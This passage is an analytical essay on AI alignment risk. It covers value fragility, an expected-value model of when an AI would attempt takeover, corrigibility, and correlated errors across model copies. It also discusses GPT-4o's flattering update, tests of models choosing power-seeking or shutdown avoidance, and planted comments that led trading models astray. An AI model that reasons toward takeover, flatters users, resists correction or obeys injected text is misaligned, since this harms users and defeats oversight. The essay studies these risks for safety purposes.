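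In a later essay, Carlsmith says value fragility holds between two agents when their values "on reflection" differ slightly and a future optimized intensely for one is worth very little to the other. Values on reflection are those an agent would endorse after thinking carefully. He separates fragility from the claim that slightly different people would fail to converge if they reflected. Two sisters who disagree about eating meat might agree after long thought, and then fragility would not be a problem between them. They might also still differ slightly but be delighted with each other's ideal world. Each sister would find the other's ideal future almost worthless only if both claims held. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values.

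He also lists values to which fragility doesn't apply. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be happy in a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible, although the reverse isn't true. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may be content with almost any future that contains none. An agent can also be "nice", meaning it gives some weight to what others value. Suppose a nice agent devotes 1% of all resources to human values. If the value people get levels off as r/(r + 0.001), where r is their share of resources, they get 91% of what they would get from owning everything, but they get only 1% if value rises in proportion to resources.

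Carlsmith suspects that the habit of imagining paperclip maximizers makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because their goal is nowhere near human values. A better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Nobody has worked out how much optimization it would take before such an agent did things that a genuinely honest and helpful one would hate.

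Fragility also affects whether an AI will try to seize power, because an AI whose ideal world would make humans unhappy may be unhappy in the humans' ideal world too. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at C. It gains by trying if its chance of success exceeds C/100. If C is 99, it needs a chance above 99%, but if human plans for the future look nearly worthless to it and C is 5, a 6% chance is enough. People could raise C by credibly promising to share resources with AI systems. This would do little if takeover were almost certain to succeed, since even an AI with C at 99 could then gain something by trying.

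### Other people's ideal futures

The general argument for fragility applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would welcome a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky gives these as examples of futures that have lost almost everything. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the lines diverge and end on opposite sides of the map.

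Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should distrust everyone, including yourself next week if you read a book that changes your mind slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and points out that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips.

This refutes the argument if we know that other people's ideal futures would be good. Slightly different values wouldn't then be enough to ruin the future, and anyone making the argument would need to identify some larger difference between AI and humans. Grace adds that human values cover a region, not a single point, and that even one person might arrive at different places in it depending on how their reflection happened to go. If an AI's values fall inside that region, its rule should be no worse in expectation than rule by some other human.

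We don't know that, however. Our good opinion of other people's values comes almost entirely from people constrained by law, rivals and the need to cooperate, and we would need separate evidence about people who escape those checks. Grace's comparison also sets a low standard. Most people would object to a random stranger having permanent control of the world, even if they would happily have that stranger as a neighbour. So the human case probably refutes the strongest version of fragility, in which any difference destroys nearly everything, but it doesn't show that unchecked power is safe.

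The other response is to accept that people's values differ and keep anyone from having complete power. Carlsmith notes that society has never depended on everyone sharing the same values, and that people live together partly because nobody gets to impose an ideal world on the rest. A reader who replied to the essay makes a similar point about population growth. If adding agents with different values always made us worse off, each of us should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, because each would have a larger share of the power. The reader doubts that we should. He allows that things could go badly if AI systems were warlike, stayed outside our culture, or formed a natural coalition against us. His argument counts against fearing new agents merely because they are different, but it doesn't apply to a single agent that holds most of the power.

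Dividing power isn't enough by itself. Suppose ten agents each control a tenth of all resources and one of them shares your values. If the value you get from resources levels off as before, you get 99% of what you would get from controlling everything. If it rises in proportion to resources, you get 10%. If none of the ten shares your values or cares about you, you may get nothing. Carlsmith imagines one agent making staples and another making thumbtacks, which isn't much better than a world of paperclips. People with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but they don't need to control everything.

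### Agents that want to be corrected

The argument so far assumes that the agent's error stays fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the error could shrink if the agent is *corrigible*, meaning that it wants its overseers to find and fix its mistakes. Even an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseers want can tell that they would prefer it to have a more accurate one. Agents that start with slightly different values would then reach the same acceptable outcome, as water falling anywhere in a valley runs to the bottom. Christiano calls this a *basin of attraction*. Such an agent might also ask permission before doing anything irreversible, which would give people time to spot an error.

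In its summary, MIRI similarly conceded that small differences in basically good intentions may not matter much if the builders get an AI to work out what people would want with more knowledge and a better understanding of themselves. Two projects might produce futures of about equal value even if one had researchers who were 20% kinder than the other's.

The basin has an edge, though, because an agent with worse values may also be less willing to accept correction. Suppose people revise an agent repeatedly. Each revision removes a share 0.3 − m of its current misalignment m, so that a more misaligned agent resists more, and new situations add an error b. The next value of m is

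m − (0.3 − m)m + b.

| New error per revision, b | Misalignment settles at | Largest starting misalignment from which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | It keeps growing | None |

When b is 0.01, people can accept a starting misalignment more than six times as large as the one the agent ends up with, but when b is 0.03, even an agent that starts out perfectly aligned isn't safe. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that tolerance for the initial error can vanish suddenly if new errors appear faster than people can correct them.

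Yudkowsky doubts that developers can easily build an agent of this kind, because an agent with almost any goal has a strong incentive to prevent people from changing that goal. If the wish to be corrected is itself a fragile part of the agent's values, the basin may be small. Wei Dai argues that the overseers may also be wrong about their own values, particularly in situations that nobody has faced before. A perfectly corrigible agent could then help them pursue a mistake more effectively, so correction makes the future better only if the overseers are themselves moving in a good direction.

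### Good compared with what?

A future could be wonderful by today's standards and still contain only a small part of the value that people could have achieved. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that this is quite likely. They think that on many moral views, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and a single serious flaw can be enough to put a future outside that range. For example, a rich, free and peaceful society might mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds or use the resources beyond Earth poorly.

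Slightly different values could lead to much worse outcomes if the value of the future is a product of several factors. With ten factors, a society that achieves 95% of each gets 60% of the possible value, while one that achieves 90% of each gets 35%, and one that achieves 80% gets 11%. If the factors added up instead, 80% of each would give 80% of the total. The argument is therefore strongest on moral views where one failure can ruin an otherwise good future, or where value is proportional to how much of the universe people use well. On views where value levels off once everyone has a good life, many more possible futures come close to the best one.

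This kind of fragility doesn't require a misaligned AI, since people could miss the target on their own. But it affects how an assessor should state the limit on loss. Suppose the present is worth 1, the best possible future is worth 1,000, and a slightly misaligned agent would bring about a future worth 110. That future is far better than today, so a limit on how much worse off people may become would let the agent act. A limit that allows a loss of at most 10% of the best possible value would forbid it, because the loss is 890. Two assessors who use different limits could therefore disagree about whether the agent's misalignment is tolerable, even if they agree on every fact about the agent.

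### When each side is right

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds when an agent's values leave out something essential, or apply it to the wrong things, and the agent also maximizes without restraint, controls nearly all resources and can resist correction. Grace's conclusion holds when training leaves only moderate errors in how much the agent cares about each thing, or when the agent mostly imitates good behaviour and people can still change it.

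Most realistic cases combine favourable and unfavourable conditions, and one favourable condition can sometimes make up for several bad ones. An agent with no boredom does little damage if it controls 1% of resources and cannot get more. In the simple model, an agent with somewhat too little boredom could control everything and still leave people with 82% of the possible value. An agent that counts recoloured copies as new experiences would be dangerous with the same power, but a survey of its values might not reveal the problem, because it would agree with people about how much variety matters.

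## Counting copies and measuring whether they err together

A developer who has trained one language model can run it in millions of conversations at once. Every copy has the same values, so a flaw that would affect 150 clients if a human adviser had it can affect millions of people. Copying increases *exposure*, because a failure that is rare in any one conversation happens often across all of them. It can also produce *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that many copies or models tend to make together, so they don't cancel out.

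Suppose 1,000 copies each run one power station, and each makes a mistake that shuts its station on 1% of days. On average, ten stations shut each day, whether or not the copies err together. If their errors are independent, 50 stations will practically never shut on the same day, but if the copies always err together, all 1,000 shut on one day in a hundred. A grid that can cope with losing 50 stations is therefore safe if the errors are independent, but collapses three or four times a year if the copies err together.

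Exposure therefore determines the expected number of failures, and correlation determines how many happen at once. If losses simply add up, expected loss depends only on exposure. Correlation matters when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures spread over time.

### Rare failures over many uses

If each use of a system has a chance p of causing a failure, n independent uses cause np failures on average, and the chance of at least one is

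1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is one in a million. An adviser who meets each of 150 clients four times a year has a 0.06% chance of such a failure each year and will probably retire without one. A model that answers a billion queries a day will fail about 1,000 times a day. Testers who tried 10,000 queries before release would almost certainly have missed the failure.

The tolerable chance of failure per use, p, is inversely proportional to the number of uses. If people will accept at most a 1% chance of any failure, p can be as high as one in 60,000 for the adviser's 600 meetings, but only one in 100 billion for a billion queries.

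Real queries differ in how risky they are, so a single p is too simple. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer in one test may get a dangerous one in 10,000 tries. If each of n queries receives one answer, the chance that at least one answer is dangerous is

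1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to get a dangerous answer. Often, though, a few queries carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst ones will be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = Cn^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries.

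Suppose only one query in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in n. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have about a one-in-460 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one-in-60 chance. A developer could expect dangerous answers at that scale even if every answer in the original test was safe.

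Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest few.

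They also tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant with a certain personality. It then answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a smaller test to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice, and their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the smaller test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

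The method is promising, but Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. A deployment with a billion queries is a million times as large as a test with 1,000. The forecasts also assume that real queries resemble the test queries, but people who want dangerous answers will change their requests until something works.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

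Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1/N²)[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. The average of N such agents is only as accurate as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians have used this conversion since the 1960s. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of language models, whose answers become more alike when they communicate.

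| Correlation ρ | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | 1,000,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a million copies count as about two independent agents. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few tests would detect, reduces that million to the equivalent of about 100.

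Correlation between copies' errors greatly reduces how large each error can be. Suppose a company lets a million copies set prices, one product each, and can absorb a standard deviation of £1 million in its total revenue. If the copies' errors are independent, each error can have a standard deviation of £1,000. If the correlation between every pair of errors (ρ) is 0.5, that limit falls to about £1.41.

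The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every copy also errs by the same amount b in the same direction every time, the average has an extra squared error of b², which adding copies does not reduce. The adviser's eagerness to please is partly an error of this kind. Averaging also doesn't help when each copy acts alone, because a client who follows one copy's bad advice gains nothing from the good advice another copy gave to someone else.

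### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model don't behave identically, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. So some of their errors are random and others are systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there was in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 models. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into

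error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed the same or rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

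This is fairly good news for a single agent, but less so for a million copies. Suppose only 1% of a model's squared error is systematic. In one run, the error looks almost entirely random. In the average of 1,000 runs, the random part is 1,000 times smaller, and about 91% of what remains is systematic. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias didn't change. They add that averaging is often impossible for agents that act in the world, because irreversible actions can't be rerun.

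Their tasks also had clear right answers, so the models' training objectives were probably close to what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly specified objective. A reward that favours flattery is one such objective, so their results are weak evidence that a flaw like the adviser's would be random.

If a model's systematic errors average zero across tasks, the systematic share of its error equals ρ, the correlation between two copies' errors. Other measurements suggest that this correlation is large. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68 on forecasting questions,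 so ten copies were about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra copies didn't help much.

### Models from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They took more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. In one collection, which covered 71 models, these pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

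Models from the same company agreed more often in both collections. Accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even when they came from different developers. Shared errors also affect supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

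They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model scored highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. Some of these rejections may be correct, since a few applicants may suit none of the jobs.

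However, in a version where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The strongest applicants had several offers to choose from, and the firms they turned down hired someone else. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but they were more accurate.

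Different models also make correlated errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no bias.

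Differences in difficulty create a more general version of this problem. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each group. Both models score 50% overall, but they're both wrong on 41% of questions, compared with the 25% you'd expect if their errors were independent across the whole test.

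In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data from Kim's study (Garg worked on both papers). They estimated the difficulty of each answer option, including how tempting each wrong option was, and measured only the agreement that difficulty couldn't explain. In the smaller collection, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

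Jo and colleagues' own method has the opposite weakness. It infers difficulty from the models' answers, so it counts a blind spot shared by every model as a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI models, they found almost no excess correlation. When they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They couldn't tell whether the models in the smaller collection err independently. In the larger one, models clustered by family and contributor in a way difficulty didn't explain, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared error is real.

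The right measure depends on the decision. Raw correlation is the one to use for estimating how many systems will fail at once, because a hard case that every model gets wrong does as much harm as a bias they all share. An assessor considering a switch to different models, or to human staff, needs to adjust the correlation for case difficulty, because the replacements may fail on the same hard cases.

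These studies also deal mainly with mistakes about facts and forecasts, but flaws in values may be more widely shared. Shapira and colleagues found that several public reward models favoured agreement on many prompts, and developers who train on similar human ratings could easily give their models the same tendency to agree with users.

### Correlated traders in a simulated market

Shared errors are more dangerous when each agent's actions change the situation the others face. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that traded shares. The researchers first gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They averaged five responses to each scenario and removed the part of each model's trades that the price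 gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders matched for each pair of models.

The more capable the two models were on average, the more closely they matched. When Ross and colleagues measured capability with chatbot ratings, capability and whether the models shared a developer together explained 48% of the variation between pairs. When they used a test of knowledge and reasoning instead, the two factors explained 58%. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself.

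They also calculated the risk that would remain if people mixed unlimited numbers of these models. A single model's unexplained trades had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010. That implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.5, so an unlimited mixture would reduce variance about as much as averaging two independent models.

The link between capability and correlation is less certain than the reported p-values of 0.001 or less imply, because they were calculated as if the 21 pairs of models were independent. Each of the seven models belongs to six pairs, so one weak model that traded erratically would lower the correlation in six pairs, all of which would also have lower average capability. The paper's appendix also lists eight models instead of seven. Their scores on the knowledge test range from 35% to 88%, and a trend over such a wide range is weak evidence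 about differences among the best models.

Ross and colleagues then built a market in one share, with traders that bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. They gradually replaced the random traders with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model, using one kind of model at a time. The traders saw a fairly accurate estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The models that traded most aggressively on the price gap did best. Acting alike helped here because the copies all pushed the price in the right direction.

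The result reversed when the shared information was false. In every round, each trader read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. As the share of language models rose, the price moved further from the true value. With no random traders left, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed and generic.

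This is good evidence that a market full of similar agents can be accurate or badly wrong depending on what they all read. It's weaker evidence that better models create riskier systems. The false comments contained instructions, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models obey. Ross and colleagues didn't give the same comments to human traders, who might also have followed them. They ran only three simulations per condition, and their simulated market was much simpler than any real one. However, similar trading algorithms did help destabilize a real market in the 2010 Flash Crash.

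### The adviser's flaw in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a stronger form of the financial adviser's flaw. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, more than three million times the typical adviser's 150 clients.

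The cause was a change in the proxy. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable.

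OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this result more weight than the testers' doubts. The trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same approval that had helped to cause the flaw. Comparing copies of the model wouldn't have helped either, since they all had the same bias.

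The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's background instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how much harm the update did, and most users may have got nothing worse than empty praise. But if the update had led even one in 100,000 weekly users to make a decision they later regretted, that would have been 5,000 people.

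### Using different models

One remedy for correlated errors is to use several different models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when this can succeed if all the models learn from the same data. They want to make it unlikely that every model makes the same mistake about the same person, and they distinguish mistakes caused by the data from those caused by chance in training.

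Suppose several banks train loan models on the same 1,000 past applications, and one good applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances. The chance that the data contain nobody from this group is 37%. If so, every model may reject the group's members, and one who applies to ten banks could get ten rejections for the same reason. Training more models on the same data doesn't help, but with 5,000 applications the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%. In general, Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the chance of a shared failure to γ can require data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ).

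If a mistake comes from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from, retraining on the same data can help. Suppose a newly trained model gets a particular case wrong 10% of the time. Suppose too that if developers keep the random numbers fixed and collect new data, the model's answer on that case changes at most 1% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that, for at least 90% of datasets, five models with different random numbers will all get the case wrong at most

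(2 × 0.1 + √0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.24%

of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that it is usually more efficient to train each model on separate data, because its mistakes are then independent of the others'.

Their proofs cover yes-or-no classification, and they leave the study of models with shared pre-trained components to later work. Still, the distinction helps explain why language models from different companies may have similar blind spots. The companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may lack the same information.

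Variety does sometimes help. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of agents voted on answers to a reasoning test. The group with the most similar answers scored 81.3%, and the group with the most varied answers scored 87.5%. But Kim's simulated firms did better with accurate models than with the most varied ones, so adding a weaker model won't necessarily help just because it is different.

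Whether mixing models reduces risk also depends on how many have to fail before something terrible happens. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a severe hidden flaw, independently of the others, and people can either give all the work to one model or split it equally among ten. On average, flawed models do 5% of the work under either plan.

| What it takes to cause a disaster | Chance with one model | Chance with ten models |
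|---|---|---|
| Flawed models do at least half the work | 5% | about 0.006% |
| Any one model is flawed | 5% | 40% |

Using ten models instead of one is much safer for running an electricity grid that can survive the loss of a few stations. But it is more dangerous if a single flawed model could design and release a deadly virus. The more correlated the models' flaws are, the smaller the difference between using ten models and using one, and at a correlation of 1 there is no difference.

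### Repairing every copy at once

A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. Correcting the same habit in three million human advisers would mean retraining them one by one, and many would slip back into it. If people used ten different models, their developers might have to find and repair ten different flaws.

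Scale can also expose a flaw sooner. A one-in-a-million failure will probably never occur in one adviser's career, but a model that answers a billion queries a day will produce 1,000 examples on its first day. This helps only if someone recognizes the failures, which is harder when users enjoy them, and if the first ones are bearable. OpenAI's rollback stopped the flattery, but it couldn't reverse decisions people had already made because of it.

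## Comparing the speed of action with the speed of correction

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. He was answering the view that a machine must always stay under its makers' control because they can step in whenever they like. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. For example, a driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if the car reaches it before the driver can react.

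People who can stop a machine may still lack the information they need to stop it in time. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies.

A machine can act faster than people correct it even if it is slow by everyday standards. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximize productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. After six months, the owner has about 1.8 million unsold bottles. If he had compared production with sales every week, he would have found the problem at 70,000. The factory's goal is equally flawed in both cases. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its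 purpose is the one they really want.

### Four parts of correction time

If a flaw does harm at a steady rate, then

harm before correction = harm per hour × correction time.

Correction time runs from the flaw's first harm until the harm stops. It is the sum of the time people take to notice the flaw, understand it, decide what to do and stop it:

T = t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_stop.

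Suppose an agent takes a actions per hour, each action does an average harm of d, and people can undo a share r of the harm afterwards. If they will accept a total harm of ℓ, the largest d they can tolerate is

d = ℓ / [aT(1 − r)].

Suppose that people take one hour to notice a flaw, four to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to stop it, and that they will accept £10,000 of harm.

| Actions per hour | Correction time | Harm people can undo | Tolerable harm per action |
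|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 hours | None | £125 |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | None | £1.25 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | None | £1.43 |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 90% | £12.50 |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | None | £120 |

When the agent works 100 times as fast and people work no faster, the tolerance falls to a hundredth of what it was. Detecting the flaw instantly barely helps, because people still spend seven hours on the other steps of correcting it. Being able to undo 90% of the harm raises the tolerance tenfold, so an agent whose actions are irreversible needs to match what people want much more closely.

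The formula can be too pessimistic, because a faster agent may reveal its flaw sooner, but it can also be too optimistic if the damage compounds. If each hour's harm is double the last, eight hours cause 255 times the first hour's harm instead of eight times. If the agent's first mistake is a disaster, even the fastest correction comes too late, so every check has to come before the action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of updating a proxy at intervals also depends on how quickly the agent acts compared with how quickly it is corrected.

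### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital made faulty trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The fault in Knight's order router was years old. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody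 checked the work.

| Time on 1 August (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read such messages. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. The eighth server began sending orders without stopping, and senior staff saw large positions building up. |
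| After 9:30 a.m. | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to misfire too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. |

By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The average loss was only about $115 per trade, so a person making one such trade a minute for 45 minutes would have lost about $5,200.

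Knight had almost 90 minutes of warning before the first bad trade but didn't act on it. Once the market opened, staff noticed the problem quickly but took much longer to understand it, partly because the account that held the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes might have limited the loss to around $50 million. People can stop a faulty system before they understand the fault, which shortens the time it keeps doing damage.

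Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the findings by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The group had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a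 program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program sold faster in response. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's sales target would rise from 900 to 3,600. The price fell about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

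At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, Duffy (2010) told Congress that the system stops trading when automatic sell orders would move the price past a set threshold, which was 6 index points for the E-Mini. Just before the pause, the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, far too quickly for anyone to review. Duffy chaired the exchange's parent company, so he had an interest in praising the system, but the official findings also describe the pause as effective.

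Individual shares had no pause that covered every exchange. According to Duffy, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. Many firms' own trading systems also paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market while staff worked out what was happening. Some shares then sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later undid much of the harm by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, but traders who lost slightly less than that got no relief.

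These were failures of software and markets, not of values. Nobody at Knight wanted the router to do what it did, and many of the programs in the Flash Crash worked as their owners intended. The relation between speed and harm still applies to misaligned agents, because it doesn't depend on why an action is harmful. The fund's program also shows that a poor proxy can do damage before anyone has time to replace it.

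A misaligned agent could be harder to correct than Knight's router. Knight's staff could see at once that something was wrong, but a mismatch in values may look like success, as it did when users liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. A misaligned agent might also have goals that give it a reason to hide the problem, while the router had no such goals.

### Finding in a week, checking in a month

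By 2026, AI systems could do some expert work faster than people could check it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack reduced the expected work to recover a secret key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

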